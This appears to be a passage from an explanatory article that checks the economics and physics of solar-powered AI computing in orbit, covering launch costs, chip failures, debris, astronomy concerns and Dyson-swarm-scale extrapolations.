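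Their launch cost of $1.6 million also suggests that Google's figure is too low. At the $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram they give for the Falcon 9 rocket, it pays for about 900 to 1,100 kilograms, or 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt. A Starlink satellite weighs about 21 kilograms per kilowatt, but it carries neither AI servers nor the large radiators they need. At 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt, launching at $200 per kilogram would cost $1,200 to $1,500 a year for each kilowatt.

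In 2024, Handmer doubted that space could ever be cheaper than spare land. He estimated that launch cost roughly $30 per watt and a ground system of panels and batteries less than $4. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink satellite would cost about $4 per watt, as much as Handmer's entire ground system. The satellite lasts five years and the ground panels about 25, so its owner would have to pay for five launches to match the panels' lifetime. Handmer's view still looks right wherever a developer can get land and permits.

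Technicians can't easily replace broken chips in orbit. On the ground, 3–6% of a cluster's GPUs need human attention each year, according to Nishball and colleagues. At that rate, 14–27% would be out of service after five years without repairs. Musk proposes running new chips on the ground first, so that faulty ones fail before launch. That would help with early failures, but the operator would still have to launch spares.

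The number of launches may be the hardest part. Musk predicted that within five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year. Patel estimated that launching 100 gigawatts a year would take about 10,000 Starship flights, or more than one an hour, and Musk agreed. Starship was still making test flights in November 2026. Musk has a financial interest in the plan, since SpaceX has promised him up to 302 million shares if it delivers 100 terawatts a year of computing beyond Earth.

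### Debris and the night sky

A terawatt in orbit would need about 3,800 square kilometres of panels. Spread along a single dawn-dusk orbit, they would form a ribbon around the Earth only 86 metres wide, so there is room for them. Keeping separate satellites a safe distance apart is harder. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that all low orbits could hold between 100,000 and just over a million satellites in total, and dawn-dusk orbits are a small part of that space.

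More panel area also means more collisions. The roughly 11,000 Starlink satellites have about 1.2 square kilometres of panels in total, so the panels needed to supply a terawatt would be a target over 3,000 times as large. Marcy notes that more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres across are already in low orbit, and that collisions could set off a chain reaction that creates more. Small impacts are survivable. More than 1,400 have been recorded on the space station, and most left only pits or surface damage. But a piece several centimetres across could wreck a satellite and is usually too small to track.

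Marcy's warnings about the night sky apply to single structures 4 kilometres wide, which would be several times brighter than Venus. Moving at 7.6 kilometres per second, a structure that size would hide a star for about half a second, not for minutes at a time, as it would according to the abstract.

SpaceX's satellites would be much smaller and fainter, but far more numerous. By Marcy's method, a satellite with ten times the panel area of a Starlink would be visible to the naked eye under a dark sky. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*). The society also worries about air pollution from launches and re-entries. If each satellite lasts five years, about 550 from a constellation of a million would re-enter the atmosphere every day.

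### How far a design study can go

Google's design study found no law of physics or impossible material requirement that would rule out solar-powered computing in orbit. The panel and radiator areas needed for a gigawatt are large but conceivable.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the design than for others. The radiation results come from tests of actual chips in a proton beam, though a few hours of exposure can't reproduce five years in orbit. The satellite formation has only been simulated. The launch price is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the learning rate. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found rates of 18% to 24%, depending on the starting point. Prices would reach $200 after about 100,000 tonnes of launches at the 24% rate, but only after about 860,000 tonnes at 18%.

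The study leaves cooling, repairs and fast links to the ground for later work. Cost and reliability depend on how often parts fail and how cheaply factories can make the satellites, so both will stay uncertain until someone has run a large cluster in orbit for several years.

### The Sun's whole output

The Sun emits 3.86 × 10^26 watts, about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Panels around the Sun could in principle capture most of this output, and their waste heat would escape into space instead of warming Earth.

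Musk told Patel that a millionth of the Sun's output would be about 100,000 times the electricity people now generate, give or take a factor of ten. The correct figure is over 100 million. He suggested launching satellites from the Moon with an electromagnetic catapult, adding perhaps 1,000 terawatts of capacity a year. At that pace, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take 386,000 years, even if no satellite ever wore out.

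If data centres' power use grew steadily by 15% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 260 years. That is just under 53 doublings, compared with 22 to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The materials would have to come from other worlds. A shell of panels at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh more than a third as much as the Moon if the panels were as light as the 100-gram-per-square-metre sheets in Binder's design. If the satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as a Starlink, together they would weigh about a quarter as much as the Earth.

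With the same panel losses as before and 10^12 FLOP per joule, such a system would perform about 8 × 10^37 FLOP/s. It could do the 10^41 operations that Cotra estimates repeating evolution would take in about 22 minutes.
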